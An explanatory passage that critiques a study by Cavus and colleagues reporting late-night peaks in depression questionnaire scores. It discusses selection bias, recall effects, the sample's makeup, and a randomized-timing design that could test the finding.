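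This explanation is more plausible because the test asks about the previous two weeks, so a person's true answer should be nearly the same at 2 a.m. as at 2 p.m. Cavus and colleagues also suggest that the hour may affect how people respond. Someone who feels low at night may remember the whole two weeks as worse than they were. All 100 forests would look the same under either explanation.

Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers were mostly women and don't represent Brazil as a whole. They consider this less of a problem for the time findings, because the data cover hours and days adequately. But the people who respond at a given hour can still be unrepresentative, however many there are. A larger sample recruited in the same way would only narrow the bands around the same peak.

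The findings about age, sex and education have better support than the night-time peak because earlier studies of other groups had found such differences. The forests agreed just as well about the peak, so their agreement doesn't explain the difference in support. Cavus and colleagues report no outside check of the peak, so they have established only a pattern in their sample. Researchers could learn more by sending the questionnaire to the same people at randomly chosen hours while they are awake. If the scores still rose late at night, the time of day would be affecting either the symptoms or how people report them.
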